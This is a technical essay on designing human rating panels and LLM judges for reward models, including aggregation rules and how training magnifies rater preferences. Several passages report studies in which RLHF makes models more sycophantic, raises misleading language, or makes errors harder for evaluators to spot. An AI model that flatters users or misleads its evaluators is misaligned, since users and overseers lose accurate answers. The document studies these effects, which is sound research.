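Using many language models as judges doesn't replace a range of people. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked 32 models to judge how one sentence related to another, using items that many people had already labelled. The spread of the models' answers on each item matched the spread of people's answers only as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human ratings per item would have. Extrapolation suggested that adding more models of the same kind would raise that equivalent number to at most 4.0.

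### Correcting the judge

Even a judge that passes the test may be systematically too lenient. A developer can correct this by having the panel rate a random sample of the items that the judge has rated:

corrected average = judge's average on all items + (panel's average − judge's average on the shared items)

Suppose a judge rates 2,000 responses and passes 70 per cent. A panel rates 100 of them, with one randomly chosen member rating each.

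| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel passes | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| Panel fails | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

On the shared items, the judge's pass rate is 10 percentage points higher than the panel's, so the corrected estimate is 70 + (58 − 68), or 60 per cent. This is slightly above the panel's 58 per cent because the judge's results suggest that the 100 sampled responses were a little worse than the rest. The standard error is about 4.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the panel's ratings alone, so combining the judge's results with 100 human ratings gives about the same precision as 140 human ratings alone.

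The correction estimates how this panel would have rated all 2,000 responses. Suppose the panel consists of five strict specialists, and ordinary users would accept 75 per cent of the responses. The judge's original figure was 5 points from the users' rate, while the corrected figure of 60 per cent is 15 points from it. Having the specialists rate more responses would make the 60 per cent estimate more certain but would not move it towards 75. To estimate the users' rate, the developer would need a random sample of users to rate the shared items.

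Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human ratings such a design needs. If n₀ is the number that would be enough without a judge, N is the number of items the judge rates, and R² is the share of the variance in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict, then

human ratings needed = N / (1 + (N/n₀ − 1) / (1 − R²))

When n₀ is 200, N is 2,000 and R² is 0.70, 65 human ratings are needed. Having the judge rate more items can't reduce this number below n₀ × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. If R² is only 0.10, the minimum is 180, so a poor judge saves few human ratings.

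Human ratings are most useful where the judge predicts them badly. In one of Kim's examples, the judge's R² is 0.8 on half of 1,000 items and 0.3 on the other half. As few as 94 human ratings can then match the precision of 200, with 33 on the first half and 61 on the second. Kim treats human ratings as the gold standard and doesn't address inconsistent or unrepresentative raters. If a small pilot overestimated R², the developer would collect too few human ratings.

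### Using the correction in training

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar correction when training reward models and language models. At each step, it compares the changes to the model that human labels and judge labels would produce on the same items. It then uses the difference to correct the change computed from a much larger set labelled only by the judge.

Full correction removes the judge's bias on average but adds random error from the small human sample. Frankel and colleagues therefore correct only part of the bias when the human labels are too few to measure it well. With a very large number of judge labels, the best share to remove is

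share of bias removed = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the judge's bias, n is the number of human ratings, and S is the variance in human ratings that the judge can't predict. In the example of 100 shared responses, S is about 0.15. If the judge's true bias is 10 percentage points, the best correction removes 87 per cent of it. If the bias is 2 points, the best correction removes only about 21 per cent, because the human sample is too small to measure such a small bias accurately. Since B is unknown in practice, the method adjusts the correction during training.

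In one experiment, the researchers kept human labels for 1 per cent of a preference dataset, or about 780 comparisons. For the rest, they simulated a judge's labels by reversing 20 per cent of the true ones. Their reward model chose the preferred response in 77 per cent of new pairs. An earlier method that always applies the full correction reached 70 per cent, and training on the human labels alone reached 64 per cent.

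Random reversals are easier to handle than a real judge's consistent bias towards, say, long answers. Frankel and colleagues therefore also used real reward models as judges, with human labels for 5 per cent of the data, and their method still performed best. But with an untrained judge that agreed with people only half the time, the method scored 71 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for human labels alone. A judge at chance level adds no information about preferences, so some of the improvement must have another cause.

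*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combined automated labelling with the work of fewer than 20 trained annotators, who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each comparison, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. People verified fewer than 500,000 comparisons, and an automated process selected and labelled tens of millions more. A reward model trained on 290,000 of the resulting comparisons outperformed the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times its size. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to the initial data brought almost no improvement. These results show that careful checking helps, but not whether the annotators' preferences match those of a wider public.

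### Allocating 1,000 ratings

The number of people also depends on what it costs to recruit and train them. If each new rater costs c_R and each rating costs c, the most precise estimate of a population average comes from giving each rater about

√((c_R / c) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

ratings, where ρ is the intraclass correlation with the rater as the common source. If a rater costs $10 to recruit and train, a rating costs $0.50 and ρ is 0.05, this is about 20 ratings per person. A budget of $500 then pays for 25 people and 500 ratings, which are worth about 256 independent ones. Five people could make 900 ratings for the same money, but these would be worth only about 90.

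The following allocations are starting points for 1,000 ratings, with the population target split into two possible questions.

| Target | People | Items and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| One person's preferences | That person | 900 items, of which 100 come up a second time |
| A profession's standard | 10 qualified people, 100 ratings each | 50 items rated by all ten, and 500 rated once |
| A population's average preference | 50 randomly chosen people, 20 ratings each | 1,000 items rated once |
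| How divided a population is on particular questions | 50 randomly chosen people, 20 ratings each | 20 items rated by everyone |

When an AI is trained for one person, a second rater would add someone else's taste. The 100 repeated ratings show how consistent the person is, and the other ratings cover as many situations as possible. The same design suits a company that has given one expert authority over its standard.

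When the ten raters are specialists from one profession, the 50 items they all rate show where qualified people disagree, and are enough for the alternative annotator test. If the specialists agreed as little as the three psychiatrists did, their average ratings on these items would still have an ICC of about 0.79, meaning that differences between the items would account for about 79% of the variance in those averages. The 500 items rated by only one specialist each add variety to the training data.

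If ρ is 0.05, 20 ratings from each of 50 people estimate a population's average preference about as precisely as 510 independent ratings would. To measure how divided people are, 50 ratings per item give a typical error of about 7 percentage points for a 60–40 split, which is small enough to distinguish a divisive response from one that nearly everyone accepts.

A developer who then collects more ratings to train a reward model can keep the shared or repeated items as a check and spend most of the additional money on new items. If the reward model is meant to reflect a population's preferences, the additional ratings should also come from new people.

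## Combining the ratings into a training signal

When several raters judge the same item, the developer has to combine their ratings into a training signal. A developer who collects only one rating per item also combines people's preferences, because the reward model fits everyone's ratings at once. The method of combining preferences can determine which response the model learns to prefer.

### One disagreement under five rules

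Suppose five raters compare many pairs of responses. In each pair, response A is more cautious than response B, and the two appear in random order. Four raters favour A by 1 unit of reward, and the fifth favours B by 6. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each of the four chooses A 73 per cent of the time, while the fifth chooses it about once in 400 comparisons.

If the developer pools all the choices, A wins (4 × 73.1 + 0.2)/5, or about 59 per cent, of the time. The reward model therefore scores A higher than B by ln(0.585/0.415), or 0.34. But the mean of the five reward differences is (4 × 1 − 6)/5, or −0.4, so B has the higher mean reward. With β at 0.1, ideal training on the pooled reward multiplies the odds of A over B by about 31, whereas training on the mean reward would divide them by about 55.

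| Rule | How often A wins in the training data | What the model learns | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every choice | 59% | A is better by 0.34 | Every choice counts equally, however strong the preference |
| Majority vote on each pair | 71% | A is better by 0.88 | Each pair has a right answer, which most raters can see |
| Unanimous pairs only | 12% | B is better by 2 | Disputed pairs can be ignored |
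| Weight raters by estimated reliability | 99.75% | A is better by 6 | Each pair has a right answer, and raters make independent errors |
| Fit a reward for each rater, then average | Not applicable | B is better by 0.4 | One person's unit of reward equals another's |

Averaging the five choices on each pair, so that a 3–2 split becomes a label of 0.6, has the same result as keeping every choice. Averaging scores is different because scores also record how much better one response is. But scores reintroduce differences in leniency, so a response scored only by a lenient rater would look better than an equally good one scored only by a strict rater. Subtracting each rater's average score removes most of this difference if the raters have seen similar items.

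Majority voting exaggerates the majority's preference. If three raters firmly preferred A and two firmly preferred B, every label would favour A, and the model would be trained as if all five preferred A. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, when one winner was picked per prompt, the first response won on 57 prompts and the third on only 14, although a majority of raters had accepted the first on 79 prompts and the third on 73. Ties are common with three raters, so an arbitrary tie-break may account for some of the gap in wins.

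The last rule is the only one in the table that gives the mean reward directly, but the mean may not be the right goal. The fifth rater's 6 is estimated from how consistently they choose B, which may not reflect how much they care. If they favoured B by only 3, they would still choose it 95 per cent of the time, but the mean would favour A by 0.2. A few dozen comparisons can hardly distinguish 95 per cent from the 99.75 per cent that a 6 implies. Careful raters would also seem to care more than hurried ones, because inattention shrinks the apparent difference between two responses in Xing's model. A rater who understood the rule could also gain influence by never choosing A.

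### What pooling hides

The pooled model goes wrong in this example because its inputs don't include who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rating but is not an input to the reward model. It can be the rater's identity, instructions or mood.

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that, with unlimited data, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the alternatives and corresponds to the voting rule of the same name. Ranking by Borda count matches ranking by average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent and equally spread for every response. The two rankings can differ when a few people care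 far more about a response than everyone else does.

Their hypothetical example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on everyone's pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly pleases the majority but badly harms the students who need the money.

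The Borda count also depends on how often raters see each response, so a developer's sampling method affects how their preferences are combined. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with two equally common types of user and three responses. Raising the third response's share of the comparisons from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the ranking of the other two, even though nobody's preferences change. The researchers then estimated people's rewards from 1,519 survey questions. For 306 of them (20 per cent), some change in how often each option appeared would have altered the ranking.

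Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model predict a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets preferred the harmful response for 25 per cent of prompts designed to get around safety training. A model that predicted a range did so for 32 per cent when the researchers used its average, but for only 13 per cent when they used the low end. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 per cent. Using the low end penalises any response that some raters would strongly dislike, which is sensible for dangerous requests but could favour bland answers on matters of taste.

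### What rater identities make recoverable

Anonymous choices cannot reveal the average reward, however many are collected. In the five-rater example, A wins 59 per cent of the time, but the mean reward favours B. Five identical raters who each favoured A by 0.34 would also choose A 59 per cent of the time, but their mean reward would favour A. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this result, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends it to any preference model in which choice probabilities change smoothly with reward.

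Linking choices made by the same person already helps, because it shows how much people vary. If one randomly chosen member of the mixed panel judges two such pairs, there is a 43 per cent chance that they choose A both times. With identical raters, the chance would be 34 per cent. The researchers use this difference to correct DPO, which doesn't use a reward model. The correction is approximate. It works best when raters differ moderately and is unreliable when one in five has an extreme preference.

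A developer can recover the average exactly if someone of every type judges every pair, but only by using the pairs on which all the raters agree. When the five raters choose independently, the log-odds that a unanimous verdict favours A equal the sum of their reward differences, 4 − 6, or −2. Dividing by five gives the correct mean of −0.4. Ordinary training on unanimous pairs skips that division, which is why the table shows B ahead by 2. The panel would be unanimous on only 0.6 per cent of pairs, so the developer would throw away more than 99 per cent of its data. If the raters' opinions were completely firm, they would never agree on these pairs.

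The researchers proved that, with more than three types of user, any DPO-style method guaranteed to find the best model for the average reward must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. They tested their method by fine-tuning a Llama model on simulated users who liked long, short or medium-length text. The model's preferences matched the true average reward on 71.7 per cent of test pairs, compared with 67.4 per cent for ordinary DPO. But the researchers resampled the three users' choices on each pair until all three agreed, which would require many more ratings from real people.

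A developer can avoid this waste by fitting a separate reward model for each type of user and averaging the models' rewards. It can then use the average to relabel the pairs for DPO. This uses all the data, but the developer has to know which type each user belongs to and collect enough ratings from each type.

### The effect of keeping disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how the raters and the rule for combining their ratings affect a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person scored five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

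First they trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black raters'. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. (The paper's results section gives these gaps as 4.9, 4.6 and 3.5.) Raters within each group still disagreed widely about toxicity, with Krippendorff's alphas of 0.33 to 0.44, so none of these models represents a view that its whole group shares.

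The researchers then trained models on all the raters' toxicity ratings, which they combined in five ways. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity scores, which ran from 0 to 1.

| Method | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each response | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating, chosen at random | 0.146 |
| Unanimous responses only | 0.039 |

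Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that voting discards the information in raters' disagreements. But keeping every rating probably also gave the models about three times as many training examples, because there were 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses. The unanimous set was much smaller than the majority-vote set, since raters disagreed on roughly 85 per cent of responses.

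Averaging and majority voting are easier to compare, because each gives one label per response. Averaging reduced toxicity by 45 per cent more, so the difference must come from something other than the number of examples. One likely reason is that three people using a five-point scale often give three different scores, and Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random. This would also explain why majority voting did little better than picking one rater.

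A language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored all the trained models. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with its scores 85 per cent of the time on average, but that does not show whether the scores fit one group's idea of emotional awareness better than another's. Conservative and Black participants rated responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did. If they have a different idea of emotional awareness, a model could serve them well and still get a lower score. The gaps are therefore good evidence that the choice of raters changes a model, but not that one group's ratings produce a better one.

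The same caution applies to the combining rules, because lower toxicity does not necessarily mean a closer match to the raters' views. The material was also narrow, since all the prompts concerned gender and the responses came from a model without safety training. The researchers sometimes told this model to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. The choice of rule may matter less on prompts with less offensive answers.

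### Weighting raters by reliability

Another approach is to trust some raters more than others. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, for cases in which nobody knows the correct answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out its two alternating steps. Starting from a guess such as the majority vote, the method does the following:

1. It estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their answers with the current guesses.
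2. It updates the guess for each item, giving more weight to raters with low error rates, and returns to step 1 until the results settle.

When there are two possible answers and a rater is equally accurate on both, the rater's vote has a weight of ln(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)). A rater who is right 90 per cent of the time has a weight of 2.20, slightly more than the combined weight of five raters who are each right 60 per cent of the time.

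The method works well when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated people sorting products into categories and found that the method recovered 88.7 per cent of the true labels from three ratings per item, compared with 85.4 per cent for majority voting. When raters made different errors on different categories, the method recovered 88.1 per cent and majority voting 79.4 per cent.

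But the method relies on raters making independent errors. Suppose three raters judge 100 pairs, and the longer response is better in 70 of them. Two raters always choose the longer response, and the third always chooses the better one. All three agree on 70 pairs, and the third is outvoted on the other 30. The method estimates that the first two are never wrong and that the third is wrong 30 per cent of the time, when the reverse is true. Repeating the steps doesn't correct this, because the wrong explanation fits the ratings perfectly.

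Majority voting would make the same 30 mistakes, but in a larger panel the weighting can do worse. Suppose two more raters join, so that three of the five are each right 80 per cent of the time, independently, and two always choose the longer response. A majority of the five is right on about 85 per cent of pairs. The Dawid–Skene method treats the constant agreement between those last two raters as a sign of accuracy, and by its second round it gives their votes more weight than the other three combined. It ends up choosing the longer response every time, so it is right on only 70 per cent of pairs.

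Researchers have studied shared errors mainly in AI judges, which often make the same mistakes because they share training data. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that a method which assumes independence can keep getting a fixed share of labels wrong however many judges it uses, even if each judge does better than chance. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) warns that when models agree on a false claim, the Dawid–Skene method can treat their agreement as evidence that the claim is true. Human raters who trained together or work in the same office could mislead the method in the same way.

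The method also cannot represent differences in values. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to the DICES safety ratings and found that it treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence. The method can even count a consistent dissenter's votes in reverse. In the first example of this section, the fifth rater almost always chooses the response that the others tend to reject. The method estimates that this rater is reliably wrong and treats each of their votes for B as strong evidence for A. These reversed votes outweigh the other four raters' votes combined, so the final labels are the opposite of the fifth rater's choices.

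A developer can detect a shared bias by including some items whose correct answers it knows. In the three-rater example, 20 such items would expose an average of six mistakes by each rater who always chooses the longer response. If an item has no correct answer, the developer can't use it to measure a rater's reliability. Removing raters, an extreme form of weighting, did not improve the reward model when Stiennon's team tried it.

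### A separate reward for each rater

If the developer knows who made each choice, it can fit a reward for each person. Doing this from scratch takes a lot of data, so *LoRe* (2025) builds every rater's reward from the same few components:

reward for rater j = w_j1 × component 1 + w_j2 × component 2 + …

Training finds the components and the weights together. Nobody labels the components in advance, but one might reflect caution and another length. Once the components are fixed, only a few weights have to be estimated for a new rater, and the method is designed to do this from a small number of comparisons.

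Later work has undermined the evidence for this method. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoRe's public code formatted preferred responses as ordinary text but rejected ones as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the preferred response from the punctuation alone. Correcting the error cut accuracy on new pairs from about 98 to 59 per cent, no better than the reward model LoRe started from.

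Eldagla and colleagues then tested a version in which each person's reward is a shared reward plus an individual deviation, with negative weights allowed so that one person can dislike what another likes. On the Community Alignment data, the shared reward predicted new choices about 3 percentage points better than the original reward model, but the individual deviations added nothing, even for people with at least 200 comparisons each. For people not in the training data, fitting a deviation to five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared reward alone. Individual deviations brought no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

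The method did find individual differences when the researchers simulated users with opposing tastes. On one test, each user's own reward predicted 91 per cent of choices, compared with 52 per cent for a single shared reward. The real datasets may contain weaker differences, or differences that this method can't represent, so the result on those datasets does not show that everyone wants the same thing.

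On a panel of five raters who each judge 2,000 pairs, each rater provides about nine times as many comparisons as the typical participant in the Community Alignment test. Shared components offer little advantage with so few people, because five raters can differ from their average in at most four independent ways. It is simpler to fit a shared reward plus a deviation for each rater, and to keep the deviations only if they improve predictions on pairs left out of training.

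With separate rewards, the developer must still decide how to combine them. Freedman (2026) proposes a vote in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*. The language model writes several responses, each rater's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting because adding a near-copy of one response doesn't change the result. This rule repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first-choice votes. In tests with simulated raters, both the voting rule and the choice of raters could change the winner substantially. In the five-rater example, a vote would choose A by four to one, while averaging the rewards would choose B. The developer can see that conflict and justify its choice if the rewards are separate, whereas a pooled model resolves the conflict without anyone noticing.

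### Written principles

A developer can also ask a small panel for rules instead of ratings and have a language model apply the rules, as in constitutional AI. The panel then has to decide only once how to handle a trade-off. If it adopts the rule "always tell users in distress that they are talking to an AI", the model can apply it to thousands of conversations that no panel member has read.

Written principles are also easier to challenge than a reward model, because anyone can read them, object to them and propose different wording. A preference learned from ratings is encoded in the model's parameters, and even the developer may not know it is there.

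But principles can hide disagreement more thoroughly than majority voting does. Suppose five people adopt the rule about disclaimers by three votes to two, and a language model uses it to label 10,000 pairs. The labels may be almost perfectly consistent, but they don't show that two people objected. A developer who measured agreement between repeated runs of the model would learn only how consistently it applies the rule. Ali and colleagues criticise constitutional AI for bypassing human disagreement in this way and say it risks imposing a narrow set of values, although they did not test it.

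The written text also leaves many decisions to the model that applies it. "Be honest" and "be kind" conflict when a user asks for an opinion of a bad poem, and lists of principles rarely include how much weight to give each one, so the model has to decide. If it learned how to do this from earlier human ratings, those raters' preferences also influence the new model, even if nobody who wrote the principles knows who the raters were.

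A developer can keep some of this information by having the panel rate sample items before drafting any rules, and by recording the votes and objections along with the final text. The developer can then compare the model's labels with each person's original ratings. If the labels match three members' ratings 90 per cent of the time and the other two members' only 50 per cent, the rules reflect the views of the first three more closely.

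## Checking whose values the model has learned

Comparing a model's labels with each panel member's ratings shows whose judgement went into the training data. The finished model can still behave in ways no rater would recognise, because optimisation magnifies slight preferences and reward models also learn from sources other than the ratings.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

During optimisation, training raises each response's reward minus β × ln(p_new/p_start), the charge for drifting from the starting model. Ideal training continues until this quantity is the same for every response to a prompt. If it were higher for one response, training could still gain by making that response more probable. So when a feature earns a bonus of δ, the charge has to rise by δ to cancel it, and therefore

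odds of the feature after training = odds before training × exp(δ/β)

Suppose a panel slightly prefers answers that end with a follow-up question, and the reward model gives them a bonus of 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would choose such an answer over an otherwise identical one 55 per cent of the time instead of 50. If 10 per cent of the starting model's answers end this way, the odds are 1 to 9. With β at 0.05, training multiplies those odds by exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55, which raises them to about 6 to 1, so 86 per cent of answers end with a follow-up question.

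The table gives the final share for other values, again starting from 10 per cent.

| Bonus | Share of single comparisons won | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% | 15% | 23% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 45% | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 94% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Ouyang and colleagues set β at 0.02 for InstructGPT. The scale of the rewards matters just as much, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

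These figures assume that training reaches the ideal result, but real training may stop well short of it. They also assume that responses with and without the feature are otherwise equally good, and that the feature is equally common on every prompt. If the starting model never ended with a question on half of the prompts and did so 20 per cent of the time on the others, the final share would be 47 per cent instead of 86, because optimisation can't magnify a feature that the starting model never produces.

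Training can make a feature more common even if responses with it get a lower reward on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that whether a feature becomes more or less common depends on the average of exp(reward/β), which a few very high rewards can dominate. Suppose every answer that corrects a user's mistake gets a reward of 0. Of the answers that agree with the mistake, 90 per cent get −0.2 and 10 per cent get 0.5, so agreeing answers average −0.13. Training with β at 1 makes agreement less common, but with β at 0.05 it makes agreement far more common, because the few answers at 0.5 gain so much probability.

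Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. For roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. They then had a model write N answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had the higher average reward and less common on the rest. A developer can use best-of-N in the same way to preview what optimisation will do, without training another language model.

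### Evidence that habits in the data reach the model

The best-known early evidence concerns people who wrote test questions instead of rating answers. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three language datasets. One of them, OpenBookQA, contains science questions by 84 writers, one of whom wrote 24 per cent of the set. A language model of the time recognised that writer's questions with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.8. Models were 12 to 23 percentage points less accurate on questions by five writers absent from the training data than on a random set of the same size. The differences were much smaller for the largest dataset, which had about 400,000 examples by 380 writers.

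People leave many more clues when they write whole sentences than when they only choose between two responses, so these figures probably overstate the risk for ordinary ratings. They are more relevant to projects like Anthropic's early one, where the raters also wrote the messages.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) traced habits from preference data to four reward models. They examined 2,500 comparisons from the models' training data. When only one of two responses used a list or similar structure, the structured response was preferred 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.18, close to the bonus for follow-up questions in the earlier example.

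The researchers then rewrote responses to add one feature at a time: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. On these pairs, the amount of the feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models disagreed with the majority of three people on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs. But they agreed with people most on structure, the feature with the clearest skew in the data. A skew is therefore not necessarily an error, since people may like lists.

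Some of the disagreement may also be noise, since no reward model could reliably match people who are almost evenly split on a pair. The training data didn't identify the raters, so the study can't show whether most of them favoured jargon or only a few did.

### What the raters fail to notice

Optimisation also reinforces faults that raters overlook. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four kinds of misleading language before and after RLHF, including weasel words and paltering (misleading with true statements). After training, more than 80 per cent of responses received the evaluator's top mark, a 48 per cent increase, but all four kinds of misleading language also became more common on the study's Marketplace benchmark. Higher scores from an evaluator are therefore weak evidence that a model has become more honest.

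Another well-known study of this problem is now in doubt. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether answers were correct, and concluded that RLHF made models better at convincing them but not at the task. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the study's code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the size of the effect in ordinary training remains uncertain.

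A developer can test whether training has made errors harder for its panel to spot. The panel rates answers from both the starting model and the trained one to questions with known answers. If it approves 20 per cent of the starting model's wrong answers and 35 per cent of the trained model's, training has had this effect. Asking the same people for more ratings under the same time limit would not reveal it.

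### Values that no rater supplied

A reward model usually starts as a language model and keeps some of that model's biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and calculated the reward each model gave to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Llama gave relatively higher rewards to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively higher rewards to words about relationships, such as "friends".

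In one comparison, the same developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma. The Llama version gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom", and the Gemma version to variations of "Love". The researchers found the same difference in the original language models before any preference training. They also trained new reward models from both families on identical data, and the difference was surprisingly persistent as they added more data.

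Preference data probably contains few one-word answers to grand questions, so training on it may leave the starting model's leanings on those questions in place. Raters should have more influence on subjects they have judged thousands of times. A developer who finds an unexpected value can train a second reward model on the same ratings but from a different starting model. If the value disappears, the ratings alone did not produce it. If it remains, the ratings are the more likely source, although both starting models may share the leaning because developers train them on similar text.

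### Testing on held-out raters

A held-out rater is someone whose judgements the developer uses only for testing. With a panel of five, the developer can train five reward models, each without one member's ratings, and test each model on that member's ratings. The test prompts should also be new. Otherwise the model may do well because it was trained on other people's ratings of them.

The model might predict 72 per cent of choices by the four raters it trained on, but only 62 per cent of Ana's. Ana may have different tastes, answer inconsistently or have rated harder items. To help separate such explanations, Geva and colleagues moved 10 to 30 per cent of a held-out writer's examples into the training data, removed the same number of other examples, and tested the model on the rest. On two of the three datasets, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points, so those writers had consistent habits that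 a model could learn. If adding some of Ana's ratings doesn't improve accuracy on the rest, inconsistency or harder items are more likely explanations.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran a version of this test for InstructGPT. They split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6 per cent by those in the held-out group. The 2.8-point gap shows that the models had not merely learned the habits of particular individuals.

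It is much weaker evidence that they had learned what people in general prefer. Everyone in the test came through the same vendors, passed the same screening, read the same instructions and could use the same chat room. If screening had removed people who valued bluntness, for example, no held-out group would have contained any. In a survey that 19 of the raters answered, nobody was over 64, and 44 per cent were Filipino or Bangladeshi. The test would also miss any shift caused by shared working conditions, of the kind that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect, because the held-out raters worked under them too.

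An average can also hide failure on the subjects that divide people most. If 5 per cent of items concern such subjects, and the model predicts held-out raters' choices on them 40 per cent of the time instead of 69.6 per cent, overall accuracy would fall by only 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy is therefore worth reporting separately for each subject and each rater.

OpenAI also hired a separate group of raters from the same vendors without screening them. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the raters who had supplied the training data. But GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, and the training raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to it 85 per cent of the time. People with very different values could agree on such an easy choice. A harder test would compare two competent models that differ in caution or tone.

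OpenAI also changed the raters' instructions, from putting helpfulness first when they produced the training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A developer who wants to know whether a model has learned its raters' standard should use the same instructions both times, or report the results separately.

The most informative held-out raters are people the developer would not normally have hired. For a medical chatbot trained by five doctors from one hospital, these could be doctors from another country, or patients. Predicting their judgments well would show that the model's preferences extend beyond the people who trained it. Predicting them poorly would matter if the model is meant to reflect the new raters' preferences too, but not if the hospital only wants its own standard applied.

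### Retraining without each rater

The developer can also use the reward models from the held-out test, each trained without one rater, to see how much each person influenced the result. The developer scores the same new responses with these models and with the model trained on everyone, then looks for features whose bonus changes when a rater is left out.

Suppose Ana gives cautious answers a bonus of 0.8 and each of the other four raters gives them 0.05. Pooled training roughly averages small bonuses, so the pooled bonus is about 0.2 with Ana and 0.05 without her. If 10 per cent of the starting model's answers are cautious and β is 0.05, ideal training raises that share to about 86 per cent with Ana and 23 per cent without her. Most of the model's caution would therefore come from one person, even though the full panel would choose the cautious answer only about 55 per cent of the time.

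Ana may still be right. If she is the only member who has treated overdoses, the company may want the model to follow her judgement on questions about drugs. But it should make that choice deliberately, and check that the model hasn't also become more cautious on questions about recipes.

Removing a rater also removes a fifth of the data, and two training runs on identical data can differ by chance. For comparison, the developer should train several models, each without a random fifth of the ratings. A change that follows a rater's removal is good evidence of that person's influence only if it is larger than the differences among these models.

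The method misses habits that several raters share. If Ana and Ben both strongly favour caution, removing one still leaves the other's influence. A panel of five has only ten possible pairs, so the developer can also retrain without each pair. If all five share the habit, no retraining on their ratings will reveal it.

### Changing one feature at a time

To find out what a reward model rewards, a developer can compare its scores for two versions of a response that differ in a single feature. But a language model asked to add the feature may also change the vocabulary or correct mistakes. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrote each response twice, first adding the feature and then removing it, and compared the two rewritten versions. Any general effect of rewriting should then be present in both.

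They reported how often the version with the feature scored higher, but the size of the difference matters too. A reward model that scores lists 0.01 higher on 90 per cent of pairs will hardly change the finished model, while one that scores them 0.5 higher on the same pairs could make lists almost universal. The average difference estimates δ, which the developer can put into exp(δ/β), although a few very large differences may matter more than the average.

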